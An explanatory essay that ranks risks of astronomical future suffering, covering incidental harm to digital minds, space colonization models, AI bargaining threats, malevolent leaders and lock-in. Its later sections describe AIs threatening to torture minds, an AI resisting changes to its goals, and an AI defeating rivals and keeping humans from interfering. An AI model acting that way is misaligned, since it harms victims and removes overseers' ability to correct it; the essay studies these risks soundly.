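# Which risks of astronomical future suffering are most likely and most severe

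## What is being compared, and how s-risks are classified

Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are possible futures that contain severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Most of the small literature on them comes from two research groups, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. On its page of open research questions, the Center for Reducing Suffering asks "Which particular s-risks are most important to reduce in expectation?" and how likely a severe s-risk is, all things considered. "In expectation" means that each possible future counts in proportion to its probability.

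On the same page, the Center lists several related open questions that bear on these two. One is whether most expected suffering is incidental, a side effect of pursuing other goals, or whether people should worry more about powerful agents who cause harm deliberately. Another is whether future suffering is tail-heavy, with most of it in a few worst cases. A third is how much of it will come from sources that nobody has thought of yet.

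### What counts as an s-risk

Max Daniel gave the usual definition of an s-risk in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*. Daniel sorted risks by scope, meaning how many individuals a bad outcome would affect, and severity, meaning how bad it would be for each of them. A fatal car crash is very bad for its victims but affects few people, while an s-risk is extreme in both scope and severity.

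In 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined s-risks as risks that would bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", relative to the expected future suffering that life from Earth could influence. DiGiovanni still uses this older definition in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. An event can meet Daniel's definition without clearly meeting this one. Suppose the expected future holds a million times all past suffering on Earth. An event that added a thousand times the past total would easily meet Daniel's definition, but it would amount to only a tenth of a percent of the expected total. Daniel's definition, which uses past suffering on Earth as the comparison, has become more common.

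Writers on s-risks often cite factory farming as a precedent, but its scope is too small for it to qualify as one. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at 10 billion or more in every year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Daniel thought factory farming was roughly as severe for the individual animal as an s-risk would be. However, *A typology of s-risks* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) requires an s-risk to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now, and factory farming is part of that current suffering.

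Mat Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a review of Baumann's later *Avoiding the Worst*, finds that bar too restrictive and would count any future with substantial amounts of suffering. Rozas also objects that if only the total matters, a galaxy full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, could count as an s-risk, which seems absurd. This second objection doesn't apply to the definition in Baumann's book, which requires the suffering to be severe. The first objection is stronger, because a high bar excludes smaller and possibly likelier catastrophes from the ranking.

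S-risks overlap with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as risks that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives an example of each combination. An uncontrolled AI could be both, while a utopia is neither. An empty universe is an existential catastrophe without suffering. "Suffering subroutines", useful algorithms that resemble the parts of a brain that produce pain, would be only an s-risk, because they could run inside a civilisation that otherwise fulfils its potential.

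Not everyone accepts the third example, because "potential" depends on one's values. Daniel's test case was a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering can call this humanity's full potential, while someone who thinks a good future must be free of severe suffering would call it an existential catastrophe. It is an s-risk on either view, because, as Simon Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, mixed futures count as long as they contain vast severe suffering. How to weigh happiness against suffering matters a great deal for choosing between work on s-risks and work on extinction, but much less for ranking s-risks against each other.

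### Three types, and some other ways to divide them

Baumann's typology, which he revised in 2022, sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal happens to cause a lot of suffering. The agents responsible are indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed to do so.

Agential s-risks arise when an agent intends to cause harm. The agent may act out of cruelty or hatred, or may use harm as a means to another end, such as by carrying out a threat.

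Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, like that of wild animals, on an astronomical scale.

Wild animal suffering on many planets would be a natural s-risk if life had evolved there unaided, but an incidental one if humans had brought the animals. Conflict is harder to classify. Daniel divided the causes of s-risks into evil intent, accident and conflict, and thought evil intent made up only a tiny part of the worry. Baumann classifies harm that agents inflict on purpose during a conflict as agential, even if none of them values suffering for its own sake. So someone who follows Daniel in playing down evil intent and someone who thinks agential s-risks are the worst may disagree only about how to classify conflict.

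Baumann also divides s-risks in three ways that cut across these types. The first separates known s-risks, which people can already conceive of, from unknown ones, which would come from mechanisms that nobody has imagined, as nobody in the Middle Ages could have imagined the atomic bomb. Unknown s-risks could be incidental, agential or natural. The second division is by victim: humans, other animals, or artificial minds. Baumann draws his examples mostly from the last two groups because he thinks people are more likely to neglect them. The third is by whether an s-risk is influenceable, meaning that someone could in principle prevent it. Suffering in a part of the universe too distant for anyone to reach is not influenceable, and Baumann considers it lamentable but not worth effort.

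He warns that the scenarios on his list are informed guesses meant as illustrations, and he does not claim that they are the most likely s-risks. Together they might make up only a small fraction of the total, with unknown s-risks accounting for the rest. He deliberately keeps each description short because of availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more representative than it is. Readers should therefore not infer a scenario's probability from how vivid it is or how much has been written about it.

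### What *Avoiding the Worst* adds

Baumann's short book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) concentrates on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable". The first of its three parts explains what s-risks are. The second discusses whether they deserve priority, with chapters on the long-term future, suffering, worst-case outcomes and cognitive biases. The third is about prevention and covers risk factors (conditions that make many s-risks more likely or worse), moral advocacy, politics and emerging technologies.

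The argument of Part II has three premises: people should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings they could help will live then; they should give priority to preventing severe suffering; and the best way to reduce future suffering is to guard against the worst outcomes. Baumann (2020) had already gone through the case for and against each premise in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, where he called all three plausible but "not unassailable" and endorsed only moderate versions.

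The book's case for prioritizing s-risks also requires that they not be vanishingly unlikely. Rozas reports that Baumann assigns them a probability no lower than one in a thousand. This is a personal judgement about s-risks as a whole, and the argument doesn't require dividing it between types. *Non-Negligible*, a more recent article from the Center for Reducing Suffering, similarly argues that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, but that there are many independent routes to one, so the chance that at least one leads there is higher than the chance for any single route. If ten independent routes each had a hypothetical 0.1% chance, the total would be about 1%. If all ten depended on one shared condition, such as large-scale space settlement, the total could be much closer to 0.1%. Neither total shows which route is the most dangerous.

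So the book does little to rank s-risks. Its second chapter, "Types of s-risks", appears to be the revised typology, since the typology's online text still refers to "the previous chapter". There Baumann says he has set aside how likely or severe the types are because the distribution of expected future suffering is so uncertain. The one exception is natural s-risks, which seem less worrisome to him because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and he knows of little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He recommends that others find out which types matter most in terms of expected suffering.

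### Four rankings that can disagree

"Which s-risk is the biggest?" can mean at least four things: which is most probable, which would be most severe if it occurred, which holds the most expected suffering, or which people can do the most about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists the probability of an unwanted event and its expectation value (probability multiplied by some measure of severity) as separate senses of the word. In an introductory essay, Baumann (2017) calls expected value a good measure of how serious a risk is, but also wants research into which s-risks are most probable, most tractable or largest.

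Two imaginary risks show how far the answers can diverge. Every number in this table is invented.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Severity if it occurs | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected suffering | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of the probability that a fixed effort removes | one half | one hundredth |
| Expected suffering prevented | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Risk B is a hundred times less likely than risk A but still has ten times the expected suffering. If the same effort could either halve the probability of A or cut that of B by 1%, though, working on A would prevent five times as much suffering. Daniel warned against skipping this last step. Even if s-risks are the worst risks, that isn't enough reason to work on them, because "worst" covers only scope and severity, and leaves out probability, tractability and how many people are already working on the problem. Neglect matters because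 the easiest opportunities to make progress are more likely to be still available. DiGiovanni adds that a problem can look neglected when it isn't, if people with other motives are already doing work that would help, such as reducing political polarisation.

The third ranking can be dominated by a very improbable risk. A risk C with a probability of one in a billion and a severity of a trillion would have an expected suffering of 1,000, far more than A or B, although almost nobody would want to organise their efforts around it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Rozas complains that Baumann's book overlooks it. The complaint is fair about expected value in general, but it applies less to Baumann's own case, which starts from a probability of at least one in a thousand. The problem is still real when comparing particular s-risks, since some of the scenarios may be far less likely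 than that. One could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but any cutoff looks arbitrary, and Rozas concedes that nobody yet has a good alternative to expected value.

### Why severity depends on ethics

Most of the moral disagreement is about how to fill in the table's severity row, which requires combining the number of victims with the intensity and duration of their suffering. There is no agreed way to do this. Duration itself can be measured in clock time or in experienced time. Daniel opened his talk with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator speeds up the mind of an uploaded woman so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If digital minds (computer-based systems that have experiences) turn out to be possible, the two measures could differ by a factor of millions.

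Intensity raises a harder problem, because some people hold that certain forms of extreme suffering are worse than any amount of mild pain, a view philosophers call value lexicality. Suppose one s-risk has a million times as many victims as another, but their pain is bearable and the pain in the second is not. Someone who counts each unbearable life as a thousand times worse than a bearable one will judge the first risk a thousand times worse. If unbearable suffering has lexical priority over bearable suffering, the second risk is worse no matter how many victims the first has.

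The standard objection to lexicality starts by replacing an extreme pain with a slightly milder one that afflicts many more people, which seems worse. Repeating this step often enough leads to a mild discomfort spread over an enormous population, which by the same reasoning should be worse than the original extreme pain. A defender of lexicality has to say at which step the reasoning fails. The Center for Reducing Suffering mentions one candidate, the point at which an experience becomes unbearable for the person who has it. The Center also observes that many views without a lexical threshold would still focus on extreme suffering in practice, if there is likely to be enough of it.

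Knutsson's objection goes further, since it would apply even if everyone agreed on how to add up suffering. It draws on the ethics of risk, which concerns when one person may expose another to danger. The relevant factors include whether the people at risk have consented, whether they stand to benefit, who makes the decision, and whether the benefit relieves something bad or is a "pure benefit" added to a life that was already fine. For example, it may be right to endanger pedestrians by driving a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, but it is not right to put them at the same risk to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson therefore does not accept that a risk is justified just because the gains to others are larger than the expected harm.

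Large-scale space settlement for the sake of creating happy lives does badly by these criteria. The people who would suffer if it went wrong cannot consent. They would also be different individuals from those who would have flourished had it gone well, so the chance of a good outcome does not compensate them. Knutsson leaves open, however, whether humans impose a risk at all when they merely fail to relieve suffering that evolved on a distant planet. Two s-risks with the same expected suffering could therefore differ in how wrong it would be to take them.

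Knutsson does not rank s-risks in this way, and the criteria would be hard to turn into a ranking. They have no weights, so they don't determine how much additional expected suffering would offset a fairer distribution of the risk. Consent also barely distinguishes one s-risk from another, because hardly any victims in these scenarios would have consented. The scenarios differ more in who benefits and whether anyone imposed the risk.

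## The case that suffering nobody intends is the largest risk

The case for putting incidental s-risks first is that few people want others to suffer for its own sake, but many accept suffering as a side effect of getting something they want. DiGiovanni thinks any given agent is unlikely to have the goal of creating suffering, and observes that most goals an agent could have would leave it indifferent to suffering. An indifferent agent chooses whatever method works best, and if that method hurts beings who have no say, the agent has no reason of its own to look for another.

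Factory farming is the main precedent. Farmers don't set out to hurt chickens, but crowded sheds are the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. DiGiovanni's figure of about 70 billion land animals killed in 2020 is out of date. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a total of 87.9 billion for 2024. Some of the gap may come from the two counts including different species, but the total rose 1.85% from 2023 to 2024 on the same method, while the human population grew 0.87%. The total excludes fish, which governments report by weight. It also excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, which uses the same UN data.

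DiGiovanni similarly thinks that, apart from corporal punishment, slaveholders mostly caused suffering as a side effect of getting cheap labour, and that their societies allowed it because they gave the victims little moral consideration.

These precedents show that ordinary people will tolerate enormous harm to beings that can't speak up for themselves. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, since writers on s-risks picked them because they went badly. Digital minds might also fare better than farmed animals, because engineers would design them from scratch and might be able to leave out the capacity for pain that farmed animals already had. And an indifferent agent has no reason to cause worse suffering than its goals require, so the argument has to rely more on the probability of incidental s-risks and the number of victims than on how badly each victim suffers.

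### How it could happen

Forced digital labour is the mechanism closest to factory farming. A civilisation spread across many stars would need a vast amount of computational work, and DiGiovanni suggests that those in power could force digital beings to do it. Nobody knows how hard it would be to design these beings so that they suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default. If it takes substantial effort or resources, some agents won't do it.

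Learning could be another source of unintended suffering. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Animals evolved pain as well as pleasure, which Baumann takes as a hint that learning may be more efficient with negative rewards than without them. But a negative number can't by itself cause suffering, because adding the same constant to every reward often leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The worry is about learners so complex that the reward signal works in them as pain does in an animal. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines an advanced AI running suffering subroutines of this kind throughout its hardware.

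Suffering could also be a by-product of gathering information. Scientists already experiment on animals, and a future civilisation could do the same to artificial minds. DiGiovanni is more concerned with detailed simulations of whole worlds. Many different civilisations would want these because they would give better forecasts than crude ones, and the extra detail might make the simulated beings sentient. A civilisation that wanted to know what sort of civilisations it might meet could simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, including the animals that starve or get eaten. Removing their suffering would take effort and make the simulation less accurate. Tomasik adds that rival AIs might simulate huge numbers of possible battles, much as a chess program searches through possible moves. Useful simulations may not need this much detail, since people predict each other fairly well without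 simulating anyone's brain.

Entertainment could also cause unintended suffering. Baumann cites gladiator fights and public executions as evidence that many people enjoy watching violence. Today's violent video games have no victims because the characters are fictional, but that would change if the characters were sentient. This is closer to cruelty than the other mechanisms, although players may want only the spectacle and never consider whether the characters feel anything.

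The last mechanism, spreading wildlife, is the only one of the five that could never involve artificial minds. People might make other planets habitable (terraforming) or send capsules of simple life to seed distant ones (directed panspermia). DiGiovanni expects that if nobody protected the animals that then evolved, each planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. The incentives look weak, because Tomasik estimates that terraforming would take at least thousands of years, while human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most and would not need habitable planets. But some people value wild nature for its own sake and would not see digital minds as a substitute.

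### Why space colonization multiplies the harm

On a single planet, energy and space would limit most of these mechanisms. Tomasik's main argument about colonization is that life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny fraction of its star's light. A civilization that captured all of the sun's output would have about two billion times as much energy as now reaches Earth, and the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. Total suffering would increase unless the computations running on that energy contained extraordinarily little suffering per unit of energy.

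Digital minds would make the growth faster. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note in *Digital Minds* that they could copy themselves quickly and might fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours. Even a mostly happy civilisation could then contain much misery. If one mind in a million were in agony, a population of a trillion trillion would include a million trillion such minds. Tomasik therefore expects, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, that many humane futures would contain astronomically more extreme suffering than Earth does today.

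Optimists accept much of this reasoning. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also hold that nearly all expected future beings live in scenarios with space colonization. They disagree with Tomasik about whether the result is good overall, a question that depends on happiness as well as suffering.

A more basic objection is that large-scale colonization may never happen. Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, compares space to Antarctica rather than to the Americas, because other planets are so inhospitable that settling them may never be worthwhile. This is a good reason to doubt that many humans will live on Mars, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines that need only sunlight and raw materials will colonize space.

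Tomasik personally estimates that if humans or their descendants colonize space, there is about a 70% chance that doing so would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate ignores happiness, so the 70% could include futures that most people would welcome. It also counts any net increase in suffering, however small or mild, so it isn't the probability of an s-risk.

The estimate comes from listing the ways colonization could reduce suffering and finding, for most of them, a larger effect that would increase it. For example, the philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, they might not be sentient if they exist, and environmentalists might want to leave them alone. Life from Earth, by contrast, is known to be capable of suffering, and humans could take it to lifeless planets.

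Who does the colonizing may also matter less than one would expect. A standard example of an AI with pointless goals is the paperclip maximizer, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik argues that it would need science, engineering and many intelligent robots to do this well, and so might run the same experiments and subroutines as a civilisation with human values.

### The comparison with alien colonizers

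Colonization from Earth could cause a lot of suffering and still reduce the total if it kept out someone worse. Tomasik tests this idea in a small model with illustrative numbers. The model assumes that humans are more compassionate than average, so colonization guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering, while colonization by a random alien civilization causes 1 unit. It also assumes a 50% chance that human values stop guiding colonization from Earth, because of either a rogue AI or competitive pressure, in which case it also causes 1 unit.

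The expected harm of colonization from Earth is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. If Earth stays out of space and aliens arrive with probability P, the expected harm is P × 1 = P units. Colonization from Earth is therefore less bad only if P is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to defend a probability that high when nobody has seen any sign of aliens, though he mentions an argument that they are quite likely to come.

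In a second version, a rogue AI causes an amount of harm h, and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. The chance of losing control is still 50%, so the expected harm is 0.5h + 0.25 if Earth colonizes and P × (0.5h + 0.5) if it doesn't. The threshold for P is (h + 0.5) / (h + 1). The first two rows below are Tomasik's own cases, and the rest use other invented numbers in the same model.

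| Harm from a rogue AI | Harm under human values | Chance of losing control | Probability of aliens above which Earth's colonization is less bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | none is high enough |

The threshold rises towards 100% as the rogue AI gets worse. Humans and aliens are equally likely to produce one, so human compassion matters less the worse the AI is, and the main advantage of humans not colonising space becomes the chance that nobody else does either.

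The last two rows show how much the result depends on the inputs. Someone who trusts humans to stay in control and to be far kinder than aliens would favour colonization even if the chance of aliens were only 19%. If human-guided colonization would be worse than the alien kind, no probability of aliens is high enough to justify it. Tomasik takes this possibility seriously because the descendants of humans would be more likely to run minds similar to human ones, and so to produce what humans recognise as suffering. The model leaves out the chance that human-guided colonization would prevent more suffering than it caused, and any war between the two groups of colonizers. It is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling whether colonization is a good idea.

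### Suffering that no one causes

Natural s-risks are the other kind that nobody intends. Baumann ranks them lowest, partly because astronomers have found no life elsewhere. That is weak evidence about animals, since animals such as fish would produce no signals we could detect from Earth. DiGiovanni points out that the absence of visible alien civilisations doesn't rule out sentient animals on the Milky Way's habitable planets, of which there may be billions.

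If such animals exist, a spacefaring civilisation might leave them to suffer. DiGiovanni gives three possible reasons, all of which apply to wild animals on Earth today. People may not care, they may care but have other priorities, or they may fear that intervening would make things worse. Better forecasting should reduce that fear. Indifference might also fade once people can help, if they tend to discount suffering that they can't do anything about. DiGiovanni thinks competing priorities are more likely to last, because future people may prefer to develop their own civilisation, or may value untouched nature too highly to interfere.

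Even so, incidental suffering could become much larger if the argument from starlight is right. Biology uses so little of the available energy that Tomasik expects colonization to increase total suffering even if every reachable planet already had suffering wildlife and the colonizers were committed to helping it. Colonizing space to help those animals could therefore backfire. DiGiovanni recommends making future agents more willing to help if they settle space anyway, rather than making settlement more likely.

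This ranking would change if ordinary physical processes across much of the universe involved suffering, because natural suffering would then already be astronomical. Tomasik gives a tentative 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in them. Few people share this view, and it is unclear what anyone could do about such suffering.

### Whether digital minds will exist and suffer

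Most of the incidental scenarios require digital minds that can suffer. Baumann describes one argument that such minds are possible, a thought experiment in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. If the person is still sentient at the end, a machine can be sentient, and if not, it is hard to say which replacement ended their sentience. Sceptics reply that consciousness may depend on biology and not just on what the parts do.

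In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They told respondents to count only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate of the probability that such minds are possible in principle was 90%. The median estimates that one will be created were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 and 73% ever. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously.

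A larger survey with a less selected sample gave similar long-run numbers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The researchers' median answers were 1%, 25% and 70%, and the public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. These figures show that belief in digital minds extends beyond enthusiasts, but they are still opinions about a question that nobody knows how to test.

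The evidence about consciousness in existing AI systems is also unsettled. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an early attempt to combine the evidence for consciousness under many theories. The combined evidence was against consciousness in language models, though not decisively, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. So it is much better established that factory farming has victims than that the digital scenarios would.

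Caviola and Saad also asked respondents how fast the population of digital minds would grow, assuming that the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within 5 years and of a trillion within 10. A few respondents expected much slower growth, which raised the means to about 89 and 498 years, excluding those who answered "never". Welfare capacity is how much beings can be benefited or harmed, so these are not estimates of how well the minds would fare.

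*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report from the research group Rethink Priorities, instead models the number of digital minds from the demand for various products. Shiller counts systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. The median estimate for 2035 is about 250 million, and the upper end of the 95% range is about 20 billion. At the median, most are consumer products such as virtual friends. The expected total, however, depends mainly on unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of simulated characters and replacements for office workers. These scenarios resemble the simulation and production mechanisms above, which gives some support to the incidental case. But even 20 billion is fewer than the number of land animals that people now kill each year, so these forecasts are far below the scale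 of an s-risk.

Caviola and Saad asked respondents to rate the expected net collective welfare of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median among the 52 who answered was 5, slightly positive, and 20% expected a negative balance. This is some evidence against assuming that digital minds will suffer by default, but weaker evidence against s-risks, which can occur even when the overall balance is positive.

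If digital minds turn out to be impossible, the incidental risks that remain are spreading wildlife and farming or experimenting on animals on a larger scale. Many scenarios of deliberate harm would shrink too, since they also involve artificial victims. Doubts about digital sentience are therefore a stronger reason to lower estimates of the overall risk than to change how the types of risk are ranked.

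### Whether technology will make suffering unnecessary

The most hopeful reply to this case is that people care at least a little about suffering, and technology will make it easy to avoid. Cultivated meat could replace farmed animals. Engineers might build digital workers that enjoy their jobs, and some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought happier minds would be more productive and easier to sell. Or the workers might feel nothing at all. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers whether AI would need subjective experience to match humans at various jobs, such as therapist or judge, and no job got a yes from a majority of them.

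Baumann agrees that this argument has some merit but doesn't think it is enough. People tend to adopt the most economically efficient solution whether or not it involves suffering, as they did when better technology made factory farming possible. Population growth can also outweigh a fall in the share of minds that suffer. If that share falls a thousandfold while the number of minds grows a millionfold, a thousand times as many will suffer.

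Suffering may also go unrecognized, and people will pay to avoid it only if they believe it exists. Caviola and Saad's respondents broadly expected the public to significantly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. Their median estimate was that humans would create only 37% of digital minds on purpose, although opinions were sharply split. A company that doesn't know it has made a sentient worker won't look for a happier design, even if switching would cost nothing.

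How much technology helps probably depends on what causes the suffering. The hope that it will reduce suffering is most convincing for production, where a buyer wants the work done and gains nothing from the worker's pain. It is less convincing for simulations of evolution or human behaviour, which may have to include suffering to be accurate.

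## The case that deliberate harm and AI conflict are the worst risks

The main argument for putting agential s-risks first is that better technology may reduce suffering that is only a by-product, but would make things worse if someone wanted suffering. When suffering is a by-product, there is only as much of it as the task happens to need. An agent that wanted suffering would look for the most intense pain it could cause, create as many victims as it could, and keep them alive to feel it. DiGiovanni thinks an AI with this goal could efficiently create enough suffering for an s-risk if it had the power to stop others from interfering.

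Deliberate harm could therefore be much rarer than accidental harm and still account for more expected suffering. If it caused 10,000 times as much suffering per computer, it would outweigh accidental harm even with a thousandth as many computers. Nobody knows the real ratio. In an older statement of its views, the Center on Long-Term Risk placed several agential s-risks "among the largest s-risks in expectation".

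### Why an agent might want to cause suffering

Sadism is the simplest motive. Baumann hopes that it will be quite rare and that social pressure and the law will restrain it, but he worries that new technology could multiply the harm one sadist can do.

Hatred between groups can involve far more people. Humans tend to form tribes, and in extreme cases one tribe wants another to suffer as much as possible. Baumann points to the many atrocities against people of the "wrong" religion, ethnicity or politics.

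Retribution appeals even to people who would never hurt anyone at random. Many believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than it would take to reform them or deter others. DiGiovanni notes that this belief appears throughout history, which suggests that it could last into the far future unless people argue against it. Dictators might also use extreme punishments to display their power.

An agent can threaten to cause suffering without being sadistic, simply because its opponent would give something up to prevent it. Most possible goals involve neither causing nor preventing suffering, which is a good reason to expect few sadistic AIs. It is a weaker reason to expect few threats, since an AI indifferent to suffering could still find them useful against someone who wants to prevent it.

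The core argument doesn't apply equally to all four motives. Only an agent with an unlimited appetite for suffering would maximize it. A sadist might be satisfied with a few victims, and someone seeking revenge might stop once the punishment seemed sufficient. A threat only needs to be bad enough to make the other side yield, though that could be very bad if the other side is stubborn and a galaxy is at stake.

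### Why anyone would carry out a threat that both sides regret

Carrying out a threat that has already failed usually leaves the threatener worse off. Rational agents should foresee this and make a deal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad human-level abilities, might fight anyway, and borrows from political scientists' explanations of war. Agents may misjudge each other because they have reasons to hide their strength or their willingness to fight. They may be unable to make binding promises. For example, a declining power may attack a rising one because the rising one can't commit to staying peaceful. Agents may also make commitments that turn out to be incompatible.

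DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of incompatible commitments in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done. The version below adds a threat and invented payoffs.

1. AIs A and B both want a resource worth 100 units, and each cares about some minds that the other could torture. If both are willing to compromise, they get 50 each. If only one insists on 60, the other settles for 40.
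2. A could simply announce that it will insist, but B might expect it to back down. So A builds a successor that can't back down. It will demand 60 and torture the minds B cares about if B refuses.
3. B can't yet see what A has done, and builds the same kind of successor for the same reason.
4. The successors meet. Their demands add up to 120, so the resource can't satisfy both. Each carries out its threat, and both sides lose 100 units, although both would have preferred any of the peaceful outcomes.

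Whether A made a mistake in step 2 depends on what it knew. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B insisting. Insisting gives A an average of 60(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, while compromising gives it 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Insisting is better if *q* is below 1/15, or about 7%. If each AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will insist, both will insist and both will lose, even though each chose sensibly given its mistaken belief.

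AIs that predicted each other accurately would do much better. In one equilibrium, each insists with probability 1/15, so they clash once in 225 encounters. If each side lost 1,000 units in a clash instead of 100, each would insist only once in 105 encounters, and they would clash about once in 11,000. The average loss from clashes would then fall from 0.44 to 0.09 units per encounter. In this simple model, worse threats do less expected damage because they make both sides more careful.

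That gives some support to Baumann's view in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* that large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialize, though he doesn't put a number on it. However, the model counts only what the AIs lose. If they care too little about the victims' suffering, they will take too many risks.

AIs may also have ways to avoid conflict that humans lack. Clifton suggests that they could let copies of their opponents inspect them, or jointly build a new AI to enforce a treaty. But early systems might be able to start a war before they could do either. Better commitment technology doesn't solve the problem of incompatible commitments, and it could encourage agents to make more threats.

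One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal. Developers would give an AI an extra goal that is harmless to violate, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds, and the AI would respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against people. Opponents would then have reason to threaten to simulate clouds instead of threatening people, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably use arrangements like this by default, but worries that hasty commitments by early AIs or their developers could rule them out. If he is right about the default, the worst conflicts are less likely than the example alone would suggest.

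### Malevolent leaders and lock-in

Sadism may be rare in the population but more common among rulers. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence in terms of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which overlap. People with these traits often crave power and may be better than average at getting it. The paper's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Malevolent people also seem more willing to make threats, which could make the conflicts described above more likely.

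The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and miss it in those who did good. Extremist ideology or political instability may also explain the atrocities better than the leaders' personalities do. Althaus and Baumann raise both problems and call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as war between great powers, "fairly weak". But they also point out that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used it relatively well, which suggests that personality matters.

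Past tyrants eventually died or lost power. In the worst case that Althaus and Baumann describe, a dictator uses an obedient AI to take over the world, leaving nobody to restrain him, and uploads his mind to a computer so that he never dies.

An AI could also make its own goals permanent. DiGiovanni argues that an AI evaluates every plan by its current goals, including any plan to change them. If its goal is to make paperclips, a successor without that goal would make fewer, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. The first AI that could defeat its rivals and keep humans from interfering might therefore determine the direction of the future for a very long time.

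Lock-in could also preserve by-product suffering, or a happy civilisation. But it adds more to the case that deliberate harm is among the worst risks, because the worst organised cruelty has often depended on a particular regime, and lock-in could stop that regime from falling. The demand for cheap goods, which can cause by-product suffering, has persisted under many different regimes.

DiGiovanni argued that this problem was urgent, based partly on a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Their median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2059. The survey came before several years of rapid progress, so this is not a current forecast. If such machines arrive sooner, there will be less time to prevent a bad lock-in, but we can't tell from the timing alone which goals an AI would lock in.

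### War between space colonies

War could also break out without any malevolence. Torres, who writes about existential risk, argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that war would be extremely difficult to avoid once humanity had spread to other stars. Evolution and self-modification would turn the colonists into different species with different cultures. These species would find it hard to understand or trust each other, and some might doubt that the others could feel pain. Each would arm itself for defence, which would alarm its neighbours and lead them to arm too. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma.

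On Earth, a government can break this spiral by enforcing the law, but it couldn't police colonies whose calls for help took decades to arrive. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too. With perhaps billions of civilisations, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against. New weapons have also often arrived before any defence against them. Even a peaceful civilisation might then strike first out of fear.

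Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, accepts that the problem may be real but asks how colonizing space compares with staying on Earth. People could modify themselves until they were alien to each other without leaving the planet, and distance might make such changes safer by isolating dangerous research. Gottlieb is replying to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who makes similar arguments, but suspects that the reply applies equally to Torres.

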